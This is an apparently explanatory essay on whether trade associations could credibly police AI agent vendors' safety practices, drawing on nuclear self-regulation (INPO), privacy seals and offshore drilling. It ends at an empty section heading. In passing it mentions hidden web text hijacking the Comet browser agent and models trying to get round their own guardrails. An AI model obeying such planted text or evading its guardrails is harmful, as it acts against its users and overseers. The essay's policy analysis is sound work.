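# Can trade associations credibly enforce safety norms on AI agent vendors?

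## What it means for a trade association to police AI agent vendors

A trade association is a body that competing firms fund and govern to pursue their shared interests. Most lobby governments and provide services to their members. A few also write rules of conduct and ask members to follow them. That idea reached artificial intelligence in 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Whether such a body could make AI agents safer, rather than just make their sellers look safer, depends on who its members are, what it can do to them, and what they would lose by leaving.

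### Agents, vendors and frontier developers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions (running code, using websites, spending money) to finish a task with little step-by-step human direction. A program that books a flight is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests one is not. The distinction is less clear in practice, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four tests to decide which systems counted in its survey of the market at the end of 2025. The system had to do most of a task on its own, though it could still depend on the user for critical decisions. It had to break down a high-level goal, which in practice meant at least three uses of a software tool without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks.

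Thirty products passed these tests and were also prominent and publicly accessible enough to study. Twelve are chat applications with tools attached, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five work mainly by operating a browser or a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, that businesses use to build agents that update sales records or answer support requests. The whole market is much bigger, since the survey left out agents that do only coding or only legal work, and one public directory lists more than 600 products.

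An agent vendor is a company that offers an AI agent, whether or not it built the underlying model. A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, and most of these also sell agents. OpenAI is both. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, is only a vendor, and its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot's position is typical. Apart from the frontier developers and the Chinese firms, the companies in the survey build mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

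The distinction matters because much of an agent's safety lies in what the vendor adds to the model. When Staufer and colleagues examined ChatGPT Agent, it asked for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Comet, once started, carried on without asking. The vendor decides which tools the agent gets, when it must stop and ask, and what it records. On the enterprise platforms, the customer also configures the agent, and neither the platform nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed.

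Most current proposals cover the few frontier developers and not the many vendors that build on their models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 that would test "Frontier-class" models, and he expressly exempted non-frontier models such as those from startups. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of three AI leaders that month and found that all of them target a small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious AI bills before the US Congress, which are also about frontier models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* reports the same focus in the duties that Australia announced in November 2026.

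Some of this would reach agents indirectly. Hassabis wants tests for models that try to get round their own guardrails, and one of the American bills would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But rules aimed at model developers would mostly miss a vendor that takes a well-tested model, gives it a company's payment details and removes the confirmation step.

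### Four jobs, one of them awkward

A body that speaks for an industry can do up to four jobs: lobby, write an industry code, check compliance, and punish breaches. An industry code is a set of rules that the body asks or requires its members to follow. The body should preferably check compliance through an audit, in which someone other than the firm checks whether the firm follows the code. If the firm passes, the body may issue a certification, a public statement that the firm or product meets the standard. A sanction is any penalty the body imposes on a member for breaking the code, from publicity through fines to expulsion.

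Lobbying is among the oldest of the four and the main one for many associations. Members' dues pay for it. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of environmental codes in American industry, Nash describes keeping those members as a constant concern. Executives from member firms sit on the board and set policy. A firm that feels pressured can quit and still benefit from any favourable laws the association wins.

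A trade association that both lobbies for its members and punishes them has conflicting incentives. Each time its staff announce that a member's agent leaked customer data, they give legislators an argument for a statute, while their colleagues are telling those legislators that the industry is already handling the problem. The easiest way to avoid this conflict is to settle the breach quietly or not look very hard. An association need not do this, and its lobbyists might even gain from being able to point to a firm it expelled. But outsiders cannot easily tell which associations enforce their rules, so they have reason to discount an association's assurances even when nobody has done anything wrong.

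One response is to split up the work. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would keep three functions structurally and financially separate. AI companies would not fund the writing of safety specifications, industry would pay for shared testing infrastructure, and evaluation would be independent of both. Another response is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes rules for firms, checks compliance and can punish violations, usually under a public regulator. The example AI companies have in mind is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms and, unlike an ordinary trade association, has a public supervisor, the Securities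 and Exchange Commission.

### Why rivals would regulate themselves, and why it tends to fail

A firm may pay to restrain itself, and help its competitors do the same, because they share a reputation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) starts from what outsiders can see. If customers and campaigners could tell careful firms from careless ones, each firm would earn its own reputation and nobody would need an association. Usually they cannot, so they judge the industry as a whole. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. A careful firm cannot easily escape this by publishing its own record, because outsiders have nothing to compare it with and may use the disclosures against it. The shared reputation is a commons, like a village pasture,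 and Barnett and King (2008) also trace self-regulation to this kind of problem. Firms may also act because they fear legislation, since an industry that appears to control itself may put off a law.

Agent vendors meet Lenox's first condition rather well. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the thirty agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. A buyer who wanted to rank vendors by safety would have very little information to use.

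Other evidence suggests that agent vendors may have a weaker motive than chemical makers did. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written environmental codes, and that these mostly represented makers of commodities, whom the public did not tell apart. Drug companies, whose products people know and value, felt no need for a code. Agents also carry brand names, and security researchers named Perplexity's Comet browser when they showed in 2025 that text hidden in a web page could hijack it. Amazon likewise directed its legal threats at Perplexity alone. Shared dependence on three families of models might still tie agent vendors together, since a fault in one family could surface in dozens of products at once. No accident on the scale of Bhopal has yet tested this.

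Even if the motive is strong enough, the members' own interests can undermine the plan. A better reputation for the industry benefits every firm in it, including those that did nothing to earn it, so each firm has a reason to free ride by leaving the cost of behaving well to others. Free riding does not always defeat a code. A few large firms may have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they support the code even when others don't, and Lenox cites work showing that firms may join because they fear the whole effort will collapse without them, provided that membership costs less than the regulation they would expect if it did.

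The firms that do join cause a worse problem. A member that has had an accident can point to the code as proof of good faith, so the firms most likely to have accidents gain the most from joining, a pattern known as adverse selection. Once they have joined, these firms can adopt the code's policies and change little else. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* found signs of both problems in the chemical industry's Responsible Care code. Later research by the same two scholars, which King summarises in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is more favourable.

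### When a threat is credible

A simple model shows what an association would need. Let c be the yearly cost to a vendor of following the code: engineers' time, slower releases, sales lost because the agent keeps stopping to ask permission. Let p be the chance that the association detects a breach within the year, and s the penalty if it does. A vendor that cares only about money complies when

c ≤ p × s

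An association can impose only a limited penalty, s. Lobstermen in parts of New England punished neighbours who overfished by cutting the buoys off their traps. Lenox uses the case to show how few such sanctions are open to a modern association. The law forbids members to destroy a rival's property. Antitrust law, which restricts competitors from acting together against another firm, forbids them to organise a boycott, and even fines are likely to worry the competition authorities. The remaining penalties work only on a firm that agrees to stay, and a firm will resign if the association demands more than membership is worth. So s cannot exceed V, the value of membership, which a firm loses by leaving or being expelled. The most an association can do on its own is set the penalty at V, and a vendor then complies only if c ≤ p × V.

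The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| | c | p | V | p × V | Does the vendor comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | No, 1 is less than 2 |
| Better detection | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Yes, 3 exceeds 2 |
| More valuable membership | 2 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Yes, 3 exceeds 2 |

In the starting case, the vendor saves 2 million dollars by ignoring the code and risks an average loss of 1 million. It still wants to stay in the association, because it holds a membership worth 10 million while doing none of the safety work. An association could therefore sign up every vendor in the market without any of them complying, so the number of members is not evidence for or against compliance.

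If complying costs a vendor 2 million and V is 10 million, the association must catch at least one offender in five each year for the vendor to break even by complying. If p stays at 0.1, membership has to be worth 20 million. A vendor with more to fix, which would need to spend 5 million, breaks the code in all three rows. That vendor is quite possibly also the one most likely to have an accident, so a regime that disciplines the average member can still fail to discipline the riskiest one.

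Enforcement is credible, then, if members expect p × s to exceed what compliance costs them, whatever penalties the code lists. V is small if membership brings only a logo that nobody looks for. It could come close to the value of a vendor's whole business if large customers refused to buy from non-members, and Nash suggests that environmental codes may work best when big companies enforce them on their trading partners. The other way past the cap is a state backstop, meaning a public power that acts, or credibly threatens to act, when the association does not. A regulator can still fine a vendor that has left the association, so s can rise above V.

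The inequality leaves out several reasons members might comply. Managers may fear being shamed in front of their peers more than losing a certificate. Engineers who work together on a code may come to see its requirements as normal practice and stop counting them as a cost. Members also learn from one another, which lowers c, because copying a method for stopping hidden web text from hijacking an agent costs less than inventing one. Sociologists have argued that shame and shared norms can sustain self-regulation without formal penalties. Lenox doubts that they did so in the American chemical industry of the early 1990s, but evidence from one industry in one decade does not show that they can't work elsewhere. The model is best read as describing what an association can count on from a member that has no conscience and ignores its peers.

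### Policies and accidents

An association can also choose whether to check processes or outcomes. A process measure records whether a firm has a given policy or procedure, while an outcome measure records results, such as the number of accidents, leaks, or purchases the user never wanted. Nash gives an example from chemical distribution. One kind of review confirms that a company has a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, and another describes how people at the site actually unload them. The second is much closer to an outcome measure, though it still doesn't count spills.

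Agent vendors publish the first sort of evidence most often. Staufer and colleagues studied thirty agents and found that vendors cited a published safety framework for fifteen of them, but disclosed any results from internal safety tests for only five. HubSpot listed security certifications and a test in which an outside firm tried to break into its system, but did not give the test's method or results.

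Outcomes are hard to measure because the number of known incidents depends partly on who is looking for them. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, and it was also among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. A ranking based on incident counts would place it below an agent whose vendor disclosed nothing and that nobody had examined. An association should still be judged by outcomes, because getting every member to adopt a policy on agent payments achieves something only if fewer agents then spend money they should not.

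People who have studied industry codes disagree about whether trade associations can police their members. Some think an industry can police itself if its members believe that one firm's disaster would be a disaster for all of them. Others think industry codes mainly protect reputations and do little to change conduct. A third group thinks an association works only when a public regulator can act if the association will not.

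## The case for self-policing: nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Most of the people who best understand how a complicated technology fails work for the companies that sell it. A government can hire some of them, but it usually pays less than industry, and some fields have few experts to hire. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US national commission looked at how other dangerous industries control their risks. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, concluded that federal inspectors would probably never know as much about offshore drilling as the oil companies do.

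Insiders can also change their rules quickly. A US federal agency must normally publish a draft rule, take public comments and revise the draft before the rule takes effect. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, counted 235 rule-makings required by a single financial law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An industry body can in principle amend its code at its next committee meeting. Some legislators accept this argument for AI. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading AI laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, because AI was likely to advance faster than government could act. The Assembly added that such a framework would not replace legislation.

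A firm that has had a near miss has good reason to hide it from a regulator that can fine it. It has less to fear from an industry body that shares the lesson with other firms without naming the firm involved. The industry body may therefore hear about the small failures that come before large ones.

Self-policing works only if firms want their competitors to be safe. Its defenders think they will if one company's accident could close them all down. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how American nuclear operators came to police themselves, Rees quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, telling his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity can come from other sources, so the public could do without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms expect governments to keep the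 industry alive whatever its members do. Rees argues that the nuclear operators' shared danger produced what he calls communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to a common idea of how a responsible operator behaves.

### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees found that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) gives much of the credit to W. S. Lee of Duke Power, a strong leader at a moment of shared crisis, and to an ultimatum that made membership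 mandatory. Ellis used to run INPO, so this is an insider's account.

INPO resembles a trade association in that utilities pay for it and their chief executives fill most of its board, but it works only on nuclear safety and does not lobby. The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar institute, and thought it essential to keep it separate from the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group, which had a record of opposing safety rules. INPO is also expensive, with about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010. It matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know at least as much as the people they inspected.

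The commission described how INPO worked around 2011, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about twenty. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were nuclear staff from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. At the site, it watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to learn to tick boxes. It posted lessons that other plants could use on a private website, without naming the plant they came from.

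INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. It gave the detailed results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. But once a year, usually in November, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, a similar or slightly larger share got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. Those with low grades usually described what they were doing to improve, and other companies might offer to lend staff. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

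Financial pressure reinforced the embarrassment. Utilities insure their plants against damage and interrupted production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL could see INPO's grades and charged less for plants with good ones. It also required each policyholder to be an active INPO member or show how it would get equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the alternative. If a utility had left INPO, NEIL's board would soon have discussed whether to cancel that utility's insurance. NEIL therefore made INPO membership very valuable, so INPO could threaten its members with a much greater loss than most associations can. INPO's long inspections also made it more likely to find problems.

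INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. INPO met with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told it about any plant with serious problems.

### Peach Bottom

INPO owes much of its reputation to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its criticism helped to remove a utility's leadership. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. Documents from the time show that INPO had influence, but they are less flattering about its inspections.

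INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the owner, Philadelphia Electric. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and the two met in private the following April. In October 1986 INPO inspected again, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty.

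The NRC learned this from outside engineers, not from INPO. Late in 1986 Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room crews more professional. They reported what they saw to the company's managers, got nowhere, and went to the NRC. Pate explained this in a letter of January 1988, which Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded to the agency. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, likewise traced the order to information that reached the NRC in March 1987. In his chronology, Pate lists earlier warnings about operators' attitudes but first mentions sleeping operators at the shutdown. INPO had correctly seen that Peach Bottom was badly run, but its inspectors seem to have missed the worst problems, and they raised the plant's grade a few months before outsiders revealed them.

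INPO had more effect after the shutdown. The company asked it to form a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the improvements would not last because the head office had not changed. In September 1987 INPO returned the plant's rating to 5. The next month the chief executive asked INPO's team, in front of his senior managers, why it was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

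In December INPO asked to read the company's internal investigation, and the chief operating officer resisted before giving in. The investigation had produced no written analysis, only seven inches of interview notes and related papers. Witnesses had described an entire control-room crew asleep, video games on the plant's computers, and rubber-band fights. In January Pate wrote to the board's committee that reshuffling the same managers would not be enough. He called for the company to bring in outsiders and hold senior people accountable for what had happened. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC, which spread INPO's confidential criticism to the people with the most power over the company.

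Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that its chairman and chief executive would retire. In 1989 the NRC voted to allow a restart. The shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

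INPO therefore helped push out the leaders of a company that paid its dues, which trade associations rarely do. But it had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown, and the company had answered with new programmes and new job titles. A grade of 5 did not close the plant in 1986, although the oil spill commission later understood that grade to trigger a shutdown. The executives left when their reactors were idle under a federal order and losing money every day. Pate's letter probably mattered, since the NRC might have accepted a weaker plan without it. But it seems unlikely that it would have worked on a company whose plant was still running.

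### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved. Ellis's slides summarize the results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". The first pair most likely means that the typical plant went from producing 63 percent of its maximum possible output to 92 percent. The second probably means that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none, and the last that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. The oil spill commission also reported far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold improvement in radiation figures since the 1980s. No American plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since 1979.

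It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, as INPO was starting its inspections. Some of the improvement may have been coming anyway. Taylor and Wolak show that the fleet's output, as a share of its maximum, was already rising from less than 50 percent in the early 1970s, before INPO existed, though they still consider INPO a major factor. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. But such a model depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO, which is the question in dispute.

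Changes in ownership offer a better test of one alternative explanation. When American states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, whose prices were not regulated. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences method to compare changes at the sold reactors with changes at the unsold ones over the same years. Several measures of safety improved after the sales, and the reactors generated more electricity. INPO inspected both groups, so INPO membership alone cannot explain why the sold reactors improved more, though it may have made both groups safer.

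Hausman's result also counts against one common explanation of INPO's success. Taylor and Wolak argue that regulated prices limited what a utility could gain by taking risks, and they worried about what would happen once ownership changed. Yet safety improved when price regulation ended. One plausible reason is that an owner selling at market prices earns nothing while its reactor is shut down, and many safety problems force a shutdown. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Safety and profit were therefore unusually closely aligned. AI agent vendors may not have the same incentive, because an agent that skips a confirmation step keeps working and customers may prefer it.

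### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's head, a steel lid about six inches thick that helps contain the reactor's pressure. The corrosion did not cause an accident, but it had nearly broken through one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

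There had been plenty of signs. Boric acid from the plant's cooling water had built up on the lid and on the fins of the air coolers, and filters had clogged with the acid and fine particles of corroded metal. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the plant, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up properly on what other plants had already learned. The NRC had also let the owner delay the shutdown that finally exposed the hole.

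INPO existed largely to spread such lessons, so the finding about the industry also applies to INPO. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its inspectors had marked the plant down, because the grades are confidential. Confidentiality helps persuade plants to be candid with INPO, but it also means the public must take INPO's vigilance on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises nuclear safety, has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants without enough rigour or scepticism, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

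Davis-Besse shows that two sets of inspectors can miss the same problem, and having two helps less if each relies on the other. In 1991 GAO found that the NRC was not routinely using INPO's reports in place of its own inspections. But about a dozen times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings were private, so the public learned less. The temptation for the NRC to rely on INPO has grown since. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho in 2026 that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections.

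### What was unusual about nuclear operators

Ellis subtitled his talk on INPO "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Part of the answer is the industry's small size. Twenty-six chief executives fit in one room and know one another, so they could not easily ignore a bad grade given in front of people they would meet again the next year. Reactors also stay in place, so inspectors can visit the same site every two years and find more or less the same machine, and an owner can't move it to a country with weaker rules.

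Most nuclear utilities served their own regions and did not compete for customers, and Ellis notes that they used essentially identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect. A utility could therefore let a colleague from another company walk round its control room for two weeks. Oil companies were more wary. When the oil spill commission considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling, the government's chief drilling regulator warned that companies might not want inspections to reveal confidential technology to their rivals. Oil executives would also want assurances that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

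NEIL and the Price-Anderson Act also gave the utilities a financial stake in one another's safety. The Act caps nuclear operators' liability and makes them all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, argues that the Act made the operators one another's insurers and that Three Mile Island made them realize it. If Devanney is right, INPO depended on a law that Congress had passed for another purpose, even though it needed no law to create it.

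Finally, the NRC could close a plant, because no reactor can operate without a federal licence. An operator that ignored INPO risked scrutiny from the NRC, which could cut off the plant's revenue. The Peach Bottom case suggests that this threat mattered a great deal.

Start-ups that hope to build small reactors are now testing how well INPO can work without these conditions. Many come from Silicon Valley, their designs differ from one another, and most have never run a plant. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place appeals to the "social license" that new and old operators share, meaning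 the public's willingness to let them run reactors. The prospect of a shared disaster has not yet persuaded most of the start-ups to join. Several may well do so later, since many still have only designs on paper, and insurers use INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

### The same argument for AI

Many supporters of self-policing in AI also base their case on expertise and speed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made with the White House that autumn. Londoño saw in them a path towards a self-regulation standard and called them "in many ways a positive step", but listed questions they left open. Cato's writers are more wary of anything that looks like a new regulator. A month earlier, in *A Constitutional Yellow Light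 on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) had argued that new governance should be limited to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules is holding back important development.

The companies themselves do not appear to think that peer pressure will be enough, since their preferred model, FINRA, answers to a federal agency. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the White House commitments need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

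Frontier AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways. There are only a few of them, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. But Trout also describes them as being in an existential race for market share, which the regional utilities of 1979 were not. They also guard their methods closely. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic examining how it trains and tests its agents would learn a good deal that Anthropic wants to keep confidential.

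Trout proposes a specialised insurer like NEIL, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would have its own reasons to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research, but does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require developers to buy the cover. An insurer for a few developers would also have no power over the hundreds of companies that build agents on their models. Those vendors have no licence that could be revoked, and many could change their product overnight, long before a team of twenty inspectors returned.

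## The case that industry codes mainly protect reputations

An insurer and a federal licensing agency backed the nuclear operators' inspectors. Most industry codes have neither, and critics think such codes improve members' image more than safety. If any firm can sign a code and nobody checks compliance, careless firms get the same badge as careful ones, and buyers who rely on it may end up worse off than if they had ignored it.

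If the code was easy to follow, the badge also gives a firm an easy defence after an accident. The code can be lax without anyone acting in bad faith, because an association that depends on its members' consent will tend to write rules that its least careful members can accept.

### Privacy seals

In the late 1990s a group of respectable companies founded TRUSTe, which let websites display a seal if they met its privacy rules. The founders preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe was a certifier, not a trade association, but like a trade association it depended on fees from the firms it judged, which paid up to $7,999 a year.

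Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He needed a measure of trustworthiness that neither visitors nor TRUSTe had, so he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave every sign-up form its own email address, so SiteAdvisor could trace junk mail to the site responsible. It installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, security exploits and links to bad sites. Edelman compared these ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most visited sites.

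| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal. Part of the gap may arise because sites with seals tend to be more elaborate, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms, the gap narrowed but remained statistically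 significant.

TRUSTe mostly relied on applicants to assess themselves and on users to complain. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything. It had withdrawn two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe's chance of catching a breach, p in the earlier model, was so close to zero that the size of the penalty hardly mattered. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* attributes the weak enforcement to financial incentives, because a certifier earns a fee for each seal it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

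The membership also got worse. TRUSTe had 28 members in January 1998, and Edelman rated none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and he rated 3.4 percent of them untrustworthy. The early members seem to have given the seal a good name, which later, less scrupulous members could use. However, Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in 1998, so he had to assume they behaved then as they did later.

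The rival seal, BBBOnLine, was stricter but did not win the market. It came from the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, and admitted only companies that belonged to a local bureau and had a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better than average, though with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could be chance. Its checks were slow, applicants had to queue, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped taking new applicants.

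TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It added that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. The first point has some force, since TRUSTe's rules put no limit on email. A tester who gave an address to one certified site received 485 messages a week, which need not have broken any rule. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of generally decent conduct, and few would have known what it didn't cover. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious limit is that his comparison doesn't show how the seal affected the sites that held it. Some bad sites may have behaved slightly better after joining.

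### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil companies' main lobby group, also writes the industry's technical standards. The US Department of the Interior, which regulated offshore drilling, often adopted those standards as federal rules. An industry representative told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could already meet. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission concluded that API's weak standards had undermined the whole federal regulatory system, because the government had based its own rules on them.

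The gaps mattered on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and eleven workers died. Cement is supposed to seal a deepwater well, and a pressure test is supposed to confirm that the well is holding. No meaningful federal rule covered either the cement testing or the pressure test. The contractor Halliburton had used a cement that repeatedly failed tests in its own laboratory.

API also fought proposed government rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require each operator to show how it would manage its major hazards. American regulators later sought a similar requirement. API resisted it for years in favour of voluntary practices, although many of its members already worked under such requirements in the North Sea and Canada. The regulators imposed the requirement in September 2010, five months after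 the disaster. API had also opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so the commission blamed differences in culture and regulation rather than the nature of drilling. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate API's influence. Worker deaths are also an uncertain guide to blowout risk. BP reportedly had an excellent drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico before 2010. Investigators of an earlier BP refinery explosion had found that managers tracked personal injuries much more closely than the rarer failures that destroy a whole plant.

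API's upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission had also listed 79 occasions between 1996 and 2009 when operators in the Gulf, including many companies besides BP, lost control of a well.

Morse stresses in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, that the separate, INPO-style institute the commission wanted was meant to supplement government regulation. Within weeks of the commission's report, the campaign group Oil Change International complained in *Compromised API set for key safety role* that the industry was pressing ahead with a safety role for API anyway. API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and kept it in-house. The Center publishes guidance, accredits firms that audit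 safety-management systems, and pools accident data from its members. This lets operators learn from one another. But pooled figures cannot embarrass a bad operator the way INPO's grades embarrass a utility's chief executive, and the Center still belongs to the lobby group that the commission had called compromised.

### Alcohol advertising

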